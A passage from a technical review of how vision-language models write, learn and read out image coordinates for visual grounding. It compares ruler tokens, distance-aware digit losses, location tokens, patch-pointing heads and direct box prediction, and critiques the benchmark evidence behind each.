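A different approach is to supply the numbers. In the formula x = 28c + d, a model that answers in pixels has to turn the column c into a pixel value. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping*, insert extra tokens, called RULER tokens, that already contain some of the results. The tokens go into the input just before the image, one for each

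i = 0, s, 2s, … , ⌊max(H, W)/s⌋ · s

where H and W are now the numbers of rows and columns of image tokens, and s is the spacing. Token i has the position id t₀ + i, where t₀ is the id at which the image starts, and its content is the pixel value p · i, where p is the width of an image token in pixels. It therefore shares a position id with the image tokens in column i, and also with those in row i.

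The standard spacing is s = 8. With image tokens 28 pixels wide, the example image has ruler marks at 0, 224, 448, 672, 896 and 1120. To write the left edge, the model could find the mark whose position id best matches the edge, copy 224 and add 76 to get 300. In the enlarged image, it would copy 448 and add 152 to get 600. The amount to add stays below s · p = 224 for any image size, so a larger screen shouldn't require arithmetic that the model wasn't trained on.

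The method depends on the coordinate frame. In pixels, one ruler can serve both axes because an image token is as wide as it is high. On the 0–1000 scale, a column of the example image is 25 units wide and a row is 50 units high, so the model would need two rulers, and new ones for every image size. Wang and colleagues converted all their training data to pixels partly for this reason.

They tested the ruler by training a model from a separate vision encoder and a text-only language model, Qwen2.5 7B, and by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which could already locate objects. Both tests used 775,000 screenshots of web pages with about 8 million labeled elements. The table shows click accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro and on ScreenSpot-V2, an easier test with phone, desktop and web screens.

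| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro | ScreenSpot-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, ids in one sequence | 26.8% | 83.1% |
| From scratch, M-RoPE | 29.2% | 84.0% |
| From scratch, interleaved M-RoPE | 29.4% | 84.5% |
| From scratch, interleaved M-RoPE and ruler | 32.1% | 85.6% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL | 34.6% | 88.2% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL with ruler | 37.2% | 89.0% |

Qwen2.5-VL fine-tuned with the ruler scores 37.2%, which is 2.6 percentage points higher than the same model fine-tuned without it. Wang and colleagues report an improvement from 31.1%, but that baseline is not a fair comparison because it belongs to UGround-V1-7B, a different model that other researchers trained on the same data.

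Interleaving the axes of M-RoPE added only 0.2 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, or about three answers. The Qwen3-VL team arrived at the same idea independently. Giving rows and columns separate ids helped more, raising accuracy from 26.8% to 29.2%. The language model's position ids therefore seem to have some effect on written coordinates, at least in a model whose encoder and language model haven't been trained together for long. How the rotation speeds are divided between the axes matters much less.

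### Does the model copy from the ruler?

The gains show that the extra tokens help, but Wang and colleagues didn't examine attention or activations, so we don't know whether the model finds a mark, copies its value and adds the rest. The ruler could also help without any copying, either because its last mark gives the approximate image size or because the model has more tokens to compute with.

One reason to doubt the copying explanation for the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL is that the model kept its original M-RoPE, whose width pairs rotate very slowly. Neighboring marks are eight positions apart, so their width angles differ by at most 0.0014 radians. That difference seems too small for attention to match a column to the right mark. For rows, the largest difference is about 0.25 radians, which is large enough to use.

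If copying through shared ids explained the gain, the ruler should improve this model's vertical coordinates much more than its horizontal ones. Splitting the errors by axis would test this. The model trained from scratch had interleaved axes, with fast pairs for both rows and columns, but it gained almost the same amount from the ruler (2.7 points against 2.6). A much larger gain in the interleaved model would have been better evidence of copying, though the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to be decisive.

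Wang and colleagues also tested other spacings and found no consistent trend in accuracy, even though closer marks leave the model less to add. A spacing of 16 did lower accuracy on phone screenshots, which are so small that the ruler may then consist of a single mark. This suggests that the model uses the marks in some way.

A direct test would leave the position ids alone and change the marks' values. If the mark 224 became 234, a model that copies from them should write 310 for the left edge of the example box. Replacing the marks with blank tokens would show how much the extra computation contributes. Schwartz and colleagues ran a similar control for their digit counts, replacing the added tokens with spaces. This removed the whole benefit. Accuracy on a multiplication task was 24.4% with the spaces, 24.7% with plain numbers, and 31.0% with the counts.

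### Losses that respect numerical distance

The digits could also be part of the difficulty, because standard training doesn't account for how far a wrong digit is from the correct one. It minimizes cross-entropy, which for one token is −log p(correct token). If the correct digit is 3 and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 whether the remaining probability goes to 2 or to 9, even though 2 would be a much smaller error.

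Fei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models*, use a loss based on distance. For a correct digit d it is

Σᵢ pᵢ · |i − d|

with the sum running over the digits from 0 to 9. In the example, the loss is 0.5 if the other half of the probability goes to 2, but 3 if it goes to 9. They give earlier digits more weight and add terms that compare the whole predicted number with the correct one. Across five models, average accuracy on RefCOCO and two related tests rose by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, these tests would miss most improvements in the later digits.

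Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models*, change the target instead. Their loss, DIST²Loss, keeps the ordinary cross-entropy and adds a term that pulls the model's probabilities toward a small bell curve around the correct digit x:

target(v) = exp(−(v − x)²) / Σᵤ exp(−(u − x)²)

When the correct digit is 5, the target probabilities are 56% for 5, 21% each for 4 and 6, and 1% each for 3 and 7. The added term counts four times as much for the thousands digit as for the units digit.

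They fine-tuned Phi-3.5-vision, which had no previous training in grounding, on 127,000 examples, with every image resized to 1024 × 1024. With the new loss, accuracy on the eight parts of the RefCOCO tests was 0.5 to 2.7 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. The mistakes also became smaller, as they should with a loss based on distance. On one part, among the items where both models' boxes fell below an IoU of 0.5, the average IoU was 40.3% with the new loss and 31.0% without it.

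However, comparing digits one at a time can penalize a close answer more than a distant one. If the correct value is 300, the digits of 299 are off by 1, 9 and 9, while 200 is off by 1 in the first digit only. The loss therefore penalizes 299 more than 200, although 200 is 100 pixels off. Chung and colleagues recognize the problem, using 39 and 40 as their example, and propose adding a close neighbor like 39 to the training target. In a toy regression task, leaving this out raised the mean error only from 0.092 to 0.099, well within the variation between runs. *DEL* (2026), which develops another loss for digits, also criticizes the distance in DIST²Loss as heuristic.

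Zhang and colleagues tried both ideas for Phi-Ground, first in small runs and then in larger ones. One version gave partial credit for digits near the correct one. The other gave the tens and units digits less weight than the hundreds digit. The table shows accuracy on ScreenSpot-V2 with each version's best setting in the small run.

| Training loss | 50,000 examples, batches of 64 | 1 million examples, batches of 2,048 |
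|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 52.3% | 84.2% |
| Part of the credit for nearby digits | 60.1% | 84.1% |
| Less weight for later digits | 57.6% | 84.1% |

The advantage of up to 7.8 points disappeared in the larger run. Giving the early digits more weight than ordinary text, with weights of 4, 2 and 1, made the models write answers in the wrong format, and accuracy fell to zero. Phi-Ground's final training used ordinary cross-entropy and plain digits.

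This doesn't contradict the gains that Chung and colleagues found with 127,000 examples. In their experiments with a robot arm, the advantage on the harder of two tests shrank from 5.3 points with about a thousand examples to 1.5 points with about a hundred thousand. A loss that accounts for distance seems to provide early information about which digits are close to one another, which a model otherwise learns from data.

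Zhang and colleagues suggest that in large training runs, the model learns the leading digits faster even without a change to the loss, because those digits are more predictable and errors in the training labels make the last digits noisy. They don't report the loss at each digit position, which would show whether this happens.

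## Location tokens, and experiments that change only the format

Ordinary digits already have useful vectors when grounding training starts, because the language model learned them from text, whereas location tokens get their meaning only from the boxes in the training data. Two teams have compared digits with added location tokens in the same model on the same data, and digits performed better both times. How well location tokens work also depends heavily on how much training they get.

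### How a model learns a location token

Every vocabulary entry has an input embedding, which represents the token when it appears in the sequence, and an output vector, which determines how likely the model is to write it. (Some models use one vector for both.) If h is the last layer's activation and w_v is the output vector of token v, the token's logit is the dot product w_v · h, and its probability is

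p(v) = exp(w_v · h) / Σᵤ exp(w_u · h)

In Kosmos-2, each of these vectors has 2,048 numbers, so the output vectors of its 1,024 location tokens contain about 2.1 million numbers, all of which the model has to learn in training.

With ordinary cross-entropy, each training step changes an output vector in proportion to

(t_v − p(v)) · h

where t_v is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Suppose the correct value is 268, and the model gives 269 and 900 a probability of 0.1 each. The step moves the vector of 268 toward h, and it moves the vectors of 269 and 900 away from h by the same amount. As with ordinary digits, the loss gives 269 no credit for being almost right.

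Any relation between neighboring tokens must therefore be learned from the data. Edges at nearly the same place can produce similar activations, so training moves the vectors of 268 and 269 in similar directions. Imprecise labels also help. If one annotator puts the dog's left edge at 268 and another at 269, the model does best by giving both tokens some probability.

In *Pix2seq*, Chen, Saxena and colleagues (2021) trained an object detector that writes each object as four coordinate tokens and a class token. Tokens for nearby coordinates ended up with more similar vectors than tokens for distant ones, which the researchers attribute to noise in the labels. The detector had no pretrained language model and was trained on COCO's 118,000 images for 300 epochs, so the result may not carry over to a vision-language model that sees each location token far less often. No comparable measurement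 seems to exist for Kosmos-2 or other vision-language models with location tokens.

The closest study, *ExpVG* (Kang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), used ordinary digits. It fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 to write coordinates as whole numbers from 0 to 100, averaged the last-layer activations for each value, and ranked the values by how similar their averages were to those for 0 and 100. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.64, where 1 would be perfect. Training with partial credit for nearby digits lowered the correlation to 0.47, although one would expect such training to strengthen the order.

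These figures are hard to interpret because the numbers 17 and 18 share a digit, which may explain some of their similarity. A language model may also represent numbers roughly in order before grounding training, and the study gives no figure for the model at that stage.

### One token for a cell or one for a value

Each location token in Kosmos-2 specifies both a row and a column, so the tokens' vectors can reflect the grid's layout only if the model learns from examples to vary them along two directions.

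Rex-Omni, a detection model with 3 billion parameters, has one token for each coordinate value. Jiang, Huo and colleagues built it from Qwen2.5-VL-3B by reassigning the last 1,000 vocabulary entries to the values 0 to 999 (*Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction*).

Both axes use the same tokens. The token 268 means a distance across the image when it comes first and a distance down when it comes second, so its output vector can't correspond to a single place. The layers before the output vector have to track which coordinate comes next and supply it. In Kosmos-2, each output vector corresponds to one place, so it could in principle match a two-dimensional position signal directly, but it is unknown whether it does.

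Jiang and colleagues chose their format because it turns each coordinate into a choice among 1,000 options and shortens a box from 15 or more tokens to four. They also say the model needs a lot of data to learn what the tokens mean, and they trained it on 22 million annotated images. If every image has at least one labeled point, each token appears at least 44,000 times on average.

Rex-Omni doesn't show whether location tokens are better than digits, because it also changed the coordinate frame and the training data. Its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, writes pixel coordinates in digits. The gain over that model was small anyway. On RefCOCOg, which has longer phrases than RefCOCO, the score rose from 83.8% to 85.2% at an IoU of 0.5 and from 31.8% to 35.2% at 0.95 after Rex-Omni's main training stage.

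Comparing Kosmos-2 with Shikra is even less informative. Kosmos-2 scored 52.3% on the RefCOCO validation set and Shikra-7B scored 87.0%, but Shikra-7B is over four times as large and was trained on RefCOCO, while Peng and colleagues tested Kosmos-2 without that training.

### Kosmos-2's image tokens have no place in the grid

Kosmos-2 also differs from the other models in how it passes the image to the language model. A resampler between the vision encoder and the language model uses a fixed set of learned query vectors to collect information from all the patches through attention. The language model receives the resulting vectors instead of a grid of patches.

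Kosmos-2 therefore has no image token for row 5, column 8. A token's place in the sequence identifies a query, which may have drawn on patches from anywhere in the image. The language model can't get a location from the right token's position id, as LLaVA-1.5 might, so the location has to be in the content of the vectors. Experiments that remove or shuffle an object's image tokens have no direct equivalent in Kosmos-2, because no set of tokens corresponds to the object.

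In *Lost in Space*, Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues (2024) tested whether the resamplers of two other models, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, keep exact locations. They trained a single linear layer to predict an object's box from the resampler's output, first with the resampler frozen and then with both trained together. The table shows accuracy on the RefCOCOg test set and on an easier task, in which the layer predicted whether an object was in a named cell of a 3 × 3 grid.

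| Resampler | Box, frozen | Box, trained together | Grid cell, frozen | Grid cell, trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 30.3% | 71.7% | 69.5% | 81.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 19.9% | 69.3% | 63.1% | 80.9% |

Guessing gives 50% on the grid task, so the frozen resamplers had retained only rough location information. A four-layer probe raised the BLIP-2 box score only to 34.5%, so the resampler's output probably didn't contain more precise information in a form too complicated for a linear layer to read. The frozen BLIP-2 resampler did better on large objects and worse on objects far from the center.

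The jump to about 70% shows that a resampler can pass on locations if its training rewards this. BLIP-2's resampler was trained on captioning and on matching images with text, which rarely require exact positions. Training Kosmos-2 to write boxes updated all its parameters, including the resampler's, so its resampler probably preserves location much better than the frozen ones. Its task is harder in one respect, though, because it receives only the image and has to preserve the location of anything a user might ask about. The resamplers in the study also receive the text, so they can collect information about the object it describes.

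### Digits against added vocabulary

To compare coordinate formats, Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained two small-scale versions of Shikra-7B on the same data: the RefCOCO datasets and Visual Genome, a large collection of photographs with labeled regions. One version wrote coordinates as decimals, while the other used tokens added for the coordinate values. Both measured positions relative to the image's size, so only the format differed.

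In a similar experiment, Kang, Zhuang and colleagues compared decimals such as 0.17 with whole numbers such as 17. They trained each version of LLaVA-1.5-7B for one epoch on the same 112,370 conversations about object locations. The table shows accuracy at an IoU of 0.5 for both studies. RefCOCO+ is a version of RefCOCO whose phrases avoid words like "left".

| Test set | Shikra, added tokens | Shikra, decimals | LLaVA-1.5, decimals | LLaVA-1.5, whole numbers |
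|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO, validation | 81.0% | 81.5% | 78.6% | 79.4% |
| RefCOCO, test A | 86.9% | 87.4% | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| RefCOCO, test B | 70.9% | 73.3% | 71.4% | 72.1% |
| RefCOCO+, validation | 72.3% | 74.3% | 69.5% | 70.9% |
| RefCOCO+, test A | 81.8% | 83.3% | 77.9% | 79.4% |
| RefCOCO+, test B | 60.0% | 63.1% | 60.1% | 60.5% |
| RefCOCOg, validation | 72.8% | 75.7% | 73.7% | 73.9% |
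| RefCOCOg, test | 73.8% | 75.5% | 72.5% | 73.3% |

On average, Shikra scored 1.8 points higher with decimals than with added tokens, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.8 points higher with whole numbers than with decimals. The direction is the same on every test set, but this is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be, because all eight results in a column come from one trained model. Training again with a different random seed could shift them all together. The tests also provide little information about precision, because they accept any box with an IoU of at least 0.5.

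Kang, Zhuang and colleagues also tested a version with added tokens, which did clearly worse than whole numbers. They added ten new digits, Loc0 to Loc9, rather than the usual one token for each value, so the model wrote 17 as Loc1 followed by Loc7. The coordinate frame, the number of tokens and the place values were the same as for ordinary digits, but the model had to learn the new symbols from scratch.

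This helps explain why added tokens do worse, probably because they lack something useful that ordinary digits carry over from language training, such as the information that 7 comes between 6 and 8. Rarity can't be the reason here, because all the coordinates in the training data are written with the same ten symbols, and each appears roughly 90,000 times even if every conversation contains only one box. The researchers offer a similar explanation for the advantage of whole numbers over decimals. When they prompted LLaVA's language model for a box without an image, it produced whole numbers, so its earlier training may favor that format.

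With whole numbers, replacing the bottom right corner with the box's width and height, or using the center instead of a corner, changed accuracy only slightly, by at most 1.8 points on any test set. The training data had a larger effect. When the researchers repeated some conversations, making training 44% longer, accuracy on the RefCOCO validation set rose from 79.4% to 82.7%. That gain is about four times the difference between decimals and whole numbers. Comparing two finished models with different training data is therefore unlikely to reveal an effect as small as that of the number format.

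### A test of the coordinate frame

*ExpVG* also compares normalized and absolute (pixel) coordinates, and normalized coordinates did better in every version tested. But the test was unfair to absolute coordinates. In the study's example, they refer to the original 640 × 640 image, whereas LLaVA-1.5 receives every image at 336 × 336. A model can't reliably convert a position in the smaller copy to pixels of the original unless it knows the original size. Qwen2.5-VL doesn't have this problem because its coordinates refer to the image it receives.

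Kang, Zhuang and colleagues have a different explanation. Absolute values are spread over a wide range with a long tail of rare large numbers, so the model sees fewer examples of each. The rarity of particular numbers could contribute, but it can't be the whole reason, because normalized coordinates also did better in a version that predicts the box with a separate decoder and writes no digits. The missing image size would affect every version, including this one.

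Ranasinghe, Shukla and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Localize Objects Improves Spatial Reasoning in Visual-LLMs*, compared three ways of writing coordinates in plain text, without adding any tokens. The first was a decimal with four places. The second was a whole number up to 224, which was both a pixel coordinate and a share of the width because the images were 224 pixels on a side. In the third, the model named one of a set of fixed anchor points and gave the distance from it.

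| Coordinates | Photograph questions (GQA) | Descriptions of a region (METEOR) | Video questions (ActivityNet-QA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimals | 46.1% | 19.6 | 37.1% |
| Whole numbers | 47.3% | 20.7 | 37.4% |
| Distance from an anchor | 47.0% | 20.8 | 37.3% |

METEOR measures how closely a description matches a reference text. Whole numbers and anchors score almost the same, and decimals score slightly lower. None of the three tests requires the model to output a box. In the region test, the model reads coordinates and describes what is there, which is the opposite of grounding. The study therefore provides some evidence about which format is good for training a model that answers questions, but none about which one yields accurate boxes.

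### Tokens for axis and place value

When a model has a thousand location tokens, each coordinate value gets its own token, so even neighboring values have none in common. Ordinary digits are reused, and the same 2 can stand for hundreds, tens or units on either axis. *Hi-Token* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tried a scheme in between, with a separate token for each combination of axis, decimal place and digit, or 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 tokens. The model writes the left edge of the example box, 268, as a horizontal 2 for the hundreds, a horizontal 6 for the tens and a horizontal 8 for the units. The top edge, 179, needs three tokens from the vertical set.

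They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 80,000 examples, once with this scheme and once with 1,000 atomic tokens, one for each value, as in Rex-Omni. They then gave the atomic version extra help by tuning its learning rate, training schedule and initial token vectors.

| Version | RefCOCO, IoU 0.5 | RefCOCO, IoU 0.95 | RefCOCO+, IoU 0.95 | RefCOCOg, IoU 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic tokens, same training | 64.1% | 23.0% | 21.7% | 10.5% |
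| Atomic tokens, extra tuning | 74.0% | 26.3% | 25.6% | 21.1% |
| Axis-and-digit tokens | 79.0% | 31.7% | 29.8% | 37.0% |

The axis-and-digit tokens are clearly better after this amount of training. They also beat atomic tokens by 9.0 points at an IoU of 0.95 in Qwen3-VL-2B, but by only 2.6 points in Qwen3-VL-4B.

Atomic tokens seem to be worse at placing boxes both roughly and exactly. Of the RefCOCO boxes that pass at 0.5, about 36% also pass at 0.95 with atomic tokens, compared with 40% with axis-and-digit tokens. The extra tuning left that 36% unchanged, so it helped only by getting more boxes roughly right.

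The simplest explanation is that each atomic token gets fewer training examples. An atomic token appears 320 times on average in the 80,000 examples, and 985 of the 1,000 appear fewer than 1,000 times. An axis-and-digit token appears 16,000 times on average. Rex-Omni's result supports this explanation. With the same kind of atomic tokens and the same base model, but 22 million training images, Rex-Omni reached 35.2% on RefCOCOg, close to the 37.0% of the axis-and-digit tokens.

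Still, the scheme changes several things at once, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. It shrinks the vocabulary, separates the axes and breaks each value into digits. A version with 30 tokens shared by both axes would show whether having separate tokens for each axis matters.

Breaking values into digits may also make boxes less accurate. In the final model, which was trained further with rewards for accurate boxes, 30.8% of boxes near a change of hundreds digit passed at 0.95, compared with 33.2% of boxes away from any boundary. This could mean that the model sometimes commits to the wrong hundreds digit. But the first group also includes boxes at the edge of the image, and the study has no such figures for atomic tokens, which have no digit boundaries.

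### The missing comparison with ordinary digits

The study lacks the most useful baseline, which would be the same model fine-tuned on the same 80,000 examples with ordinary digits. Its scores for ordinary digits come from the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which writes coordinates in pixels and received none of this training. The results therefore show that axis-and-digit tokens are better than atomic tokens, but not whether they are better than plain text. The poor result of the new digits in *ExpVG* is a reason to doubt that axis-and-digit tokens are better than plain text.

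The scores for the original model also look wrong. On RefCOCOg, Zhu and colleagues give it 44.1% at an IoU of 0.5 and 3.2% at 0.95, while Jiang and colleagues measured 83.8% and 31.8%. The two studies report nearly the same score for Rex-Omni (36.3% and 36.6% at 0.95), so a general difference in scoring is unlikely. One possible cause is a mistake in converting Qwen's pixel coordinates to the 0–999 scale. More than half of the original model's boxes on RefCOCO had an IoU between 0.5 and 0.7, and only 3.7% reached 0.9, roughly as expected if the conversion shifted or stretched every box.

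If Jiang and colleagues are right, the original model was already more accurate on RefCOCOg with ordinary digits than it was with atomic tokens after fine-tuning, and about five points less accurate than with axis-and-digit tokens. Fine-tuning it with ordinary digits could plausibly close that gap.

The amount of training affects accuracy so much that it might also change how the formats rank. After 30,000 examples, the axis-and-digit version scored 77.9% on RefCOCO at an IoU of 0.5 and only 5.4% at 0.95. After 80,000, it scored 79.0% and 31.7%. The additional examples alone raised accuracy at 0.95 by 26.3 points, three times the format's original lead over atomic tokens. A comparison at a single amount of training may mostly measure which format the model learns faster.

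### Coordinates built from the encoder's position table

In all these schemes, the model has to learn how its coordinate symbols relate to places in the image. *PhysMoE* provides part of that relation from the start, because it takes its coordinate vectors from the vision encoder's position table, which has 48 × 48 entries. The vector for a point (x, y) is

e(x, y) = W · P(x, y) + b

P(x, y) is the position vector at that point, and W and b are the parameters of a learned linear layer that converts the vector to the length the language model uses. For a point between table entries, the model takes a weighted average of the four nearest entries. If the point is a quarter of the way from the left column to the right one and halfway between two rows, the two left entries get a weight of 0.375 each, and the two right entries get 0.125 each.

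Neighboring points therefore have similar vectors before training begins. Of the formats in this section, this one connects coordinates most directly to the model's internal position information.

The connection applies only to coordinates the model takes as input, either from the user's request or from the part of the answer it has already given. The table provides the vectors for these coordinates. To produce a coordinate, the model uses a separate small network that converts the last activation into two numbers between 0 and 1. The table lookup therefore doesn't affect the answer when someone asks for a single point without mentioning any coordinates. It can affect the second corner of a box, because the model has already taken the first corner back in as input.

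To test whether the table was a good choice, the researchers gave the model three sources at once and let it learn how to weight them: the table, a fixed code made of sine waves, and the image features at the point. By the end of training, the table accounted for more than 97% of the combined vector's size, the image features for about 3%, and the sine waves for less than 1%. These percentages don't measure how useful each source was, and the researchers report no accuracy for a version trained without the table.

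The benchmark results don't settle it either. The 9-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2 on nine pointing and path-drawing tests, up from 64.1 for the model it started from, but it had also trained on about 12 million more examples. The largest gains were in pointing, although the team argues that the encoding helps most with paths, where each point depends on the ones before it. On one test of pointing at the usable part of an object, the score rose from 42.9 to 82.2, while the two path scores rose by 6.2 and 2.3. The path tests use a different scoring formula, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but they give no sign of a special advantage for paths.

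A stricter test would change the vector that is fed back into the model. After the model outputs the top left corner of a box, one could replace that corner's vector with the vector of a point farther to the right and check whether the bottom right corner also moves. If it does, the model uses the first corner's position, and not only the image, to predict the second.

### What accuracy can reveal about internal circuits

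Chen, Saxena and colleagues based *Pix2seq* on the idea that if a network knows what the objects are and where they are, "we just need to teach it how to read them out". If that is right, the format affects only the readout, and the earlier layers locate the object in the same way however its coordinates are spelled. The small differences in accuracy between spellings in Shikra and LLaVA-1.5 fit this idea but don't confirm it, because two versions of a model could be equally accurate even if one took positions from the encoder's code and the other from the language model's position ids.

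A large difference is just as ambiguous. If atomic tokens produce worse boxes, the model may locate the object correctly but have poorly trained output vectors for 268 and its neighbors, or training on unfamiliar tokens could have damaged the earlier layers.

A difference in score may reflect something other than how accurately a model locates objects. Rex-Omni's second training stage, which rewards accurate answers, raised its score on VisDrone, a set of drone photographs full of small objects, from 55.6% to 61.6% without changing the output format. The score rose because the model learned to stop repeating boxes. When Jiang and colleagues deleted repeated boxes from the answers, the score was 62.3% before the second stage and 62.1% after it.

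A matched comparison can show that the way coordinates are written affects how much a model learns from a given amount of data. To find out where in the network the effect arises, one could train two versions of the same model, one with digits and one with location tokens, and run the lower layers of the first with the upper layers of the second. If the combined model still draws good boxes, the lower layers represent location in a form that both sets of upper layers can use. However, because the two versions start from the same model, they may remain compatible simply because training changed their lower layers very little. Running the original model's lower layers with the second version's upper layers would serve as a control.

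## Reading a location without writing coordinates

Some systems get a location from a vision-language model without having it write any numbers. A small added network reads the model's activations and either selects an image patch or outputs a box. If this works, the activations must contain the location before the model expresses it in any coordinate format. But developers usually train the model along with the added network, so it can be hard to tell whether the activations contained the location before that training.

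### Pointing at a patch

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Actor*, trained Qwen2-VL models to click on controls in screenshots. The model writes a click command as usual, but in place of the coordinates it writes a special token. The system takes this token's vector h from the last layer, along with the vectors that the vision encoder produced for the image. An added attention layer first lets the image vectors exchange information, so that patches of the same button become more alike. Two small networks then convert h into a vector z and each image vector into a vector zᵢ of the same length d. The attention that image token i receives is

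aᵢ = exp(z · zᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(z · zⱼ / √d)

and the program clicks where this value is highest.

During training, every image token that overlaps the target's box counts as correct. The example box, from (300, 100) to (580, 400), overlaps 11 columns and 12 rows of 28-pixel tokens, so each of these 132 tokens gets a target of 1/132 and all others get 0. The model can attend to any part of the button without a large penalty, whereas a model that writes a point's coordinates learns to reproduce one pair of numbers.

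For comparison, the researchers trained the same Qwen2-VL-7B on the same data to write coordinates as decimals.

| Answer | ScreenSpot-Pro | ScreenSpot-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Points at patches | 40.7% | 89.5% |
| Writes a point | 15.6% | 87.0% |
| Writes a box | 13.8% | 84.4% |

The gap is 2.5 points on ordinary screens and 25 points on the high-resolution screens of ScreenSpot-Pro. This pattern makes sense because, with a pointing model, the program converts columns to fractions of the image's width.

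The gap on ScreenSpot-Pro probably overstates how much writing coordinates reduces accuracy, though. In the models that wrote coordinates, accuracy on this benchmark peaked early in training and then declined. Other teams' coordinate-writing models, built on the same Qwen2-VL-7B but trained on different data, reach 31.1% and 35.7%. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, pointing scores 44.6%, while Wang and colleagues' version of that model fine-tuned on most of the same data to write pixel coordinates scored 34.6%.

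Pointing also requires less information than writing a coordinate. The special token's vector can match the right patch even if it encodes only "round red button with a cross", and the program then looks up that patch's position. A correct click therefore shows that the model can identify the target, but not that the language model represents the target's position.

### Using the model's own attention

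*GUI-AIMA* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2025) locates the target without an added network. It puts a special token after the image and the request, and reads how strongly that token attends to each image token in every attention head of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The prediction is a weighted sum of these attention maps. To set the weights, the method picks the word of the request whose vectors are most similar to those of the image tokens, and gives more weight to heads in which that word attends strongly to the image. Training adjusts the whole model so that the sum is concentrated on the target.

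To test whether the weights pick out useful heads, the researchers kept only some of them.

| Heads kept | ScreenSpot-V2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All | 92.1% | 53.8% |
| The 30% with the highest weights | 91.0% | 53.5% |
| The 30% with the lowest weights | 76.6% | 38.1% |

The top 30% of heads, mostly in the middle and late layers, contain nearly all the information needed for the prediction. The heads with the lowest weights do clearly worse but still find most targets on ordinary screens, so the location is spread over many heads. The test most likely removed the other heads only from the sum, since a model that lost 70% of its heads would be unlikely to keep its accuracy. If so, the test shows which attention maps contain the location, but not which heads the model needs to find the target.

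In LLaVA-1.5, without further training, three well-chosen localization heads were enough to draw good boxes. The result here comes from a model after further training, which could have made many heads attend to the target. When Zhou and colleagues trained a version that weighted all heads equally, it scored 40.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro after 45,000 examples, only 1.9 points less than with the chosen weights.

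Some evidence suggests that the training builds on attention that was already useful. With the same 45,000 examples and kind of patch labels, the method scored 42.1%, while GUI-Actor's added network scored 36.0%. The method helped InternVL3.5-2B much less, raising its ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy from 12.2% to 16.0%. Pointing bypasses both models' coordinate formats, so InternVL's tiles or smaller size seem more likely to explain the smaller gain.

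### Placing the click within a patch

Choosing a patch gives only a coarse location. On ScreenSpot-Pro, 158 of *GUI-AIMA*'s wrong clicks would have been correct if the target's box had been one patch larger in each dimension. Running the model again on an enlarged crop reduced this number to 39.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-JEV*, add a second step instead. After the pointer has picked a patch, another small network picks one of 8 × 8 cells inside it. For column c of the image tokens, cell u within that column (counted from 0 to 7) and W columns in total, the horizontal position is

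x = (8c + u + ½) / (8W)

The center of the example box is at x = 440 pixels, which lies in column 15 of 40, 20 pixels from the column's left side. This offset falls in cell 5 of the column, which gives x = 125.5/320 = 0.392 of the image width, less than one pixel from the true position.

The system scores 97.7% on ScreenSpot-V2 and 79.95% on the harder ScreenSpot-Pro, where it beats Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max by 6.5 points. Pointing is therefore competitive with current models. But there is no coordinate-writing version with the same training, so the lead may come partly from the two million localization examples.

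### Predicting the box as four continuous numbers

Predicting a box directly is a stricter test than pointing, because the position has to be in the vector that the added network reads. *Jag* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind Hi-Token, does this with Qwen3.5-0.8B. It takes the last layer's vector at the final input token, just before the model would start its answer. A network with about half a million parameters converts this vector into the box's center, width and height as fractions of the image's dimensions. For the example box, the correct output is 0.393, 0.446, 0.250 and 0.536.

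They also fine-tuned the same model on the same data to write these four values as digits on the 0–1000 scale. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the two versions scored nearly the same. Direct prediction reached 91.3% on RefCOCO, 85.8% on RefCOCO+ and 87.7% on RefCOCOg, while writing digits reached 90.9%, 85.8% and 88.5%. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, writing digits scored higher on all three datasets.

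So a model can have a good estimate of the whole box before it writes the first digit, at least after training for that purpose. How the network outputs the numbers also matters. When four separate classifiers each chose a coordinate value from the same vector, accuracy on RefCOCO was 73.5%, compared with 89.6% for continuous numbers after the same 80,000 examples. The training loss also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing from discrete values.

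### Checking a predicted box in digits

*LOCUS* (Talha, 2026) combines both kinds of answer in one model, Qwen3-VL-2B. An added network predicts a draft box from a special token's vector. *LOCUS* then rounds the draft to the 0–1000 scale and writes it in the digits the model would normally use, and the model checks all the digits at once.

A draft might start with 271 where the model on its own would write 268. In one pass, the model predicts the digit at each place from the draft's earlier digits. It predicts 2 for the first digit and 6 for the second. The program keeps the 2, replaces the 7 with 6, and fills in the remaining digits with the model's other predictions from that pass. Those predictions were based on the wrong second digit, so the model has to check the new draft. When a pass changes nothing, the draft matches what the model would have written one digit at a time, apart from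 small rounding effects. This takes 5.6 passes on average instead of 18.5 writing steps.

The check therefore reaches the model's ordinary written answer sooner but doesn't improve it. The interesting comparison is between the draft and the written answer, which come from the same weights. The table gives average accuracy over the validation and test sets of RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg.

| IoU threshold | Predicted box | Written digits |
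|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| 0.75 | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| 0.9 | 54.9% | 59.1% |

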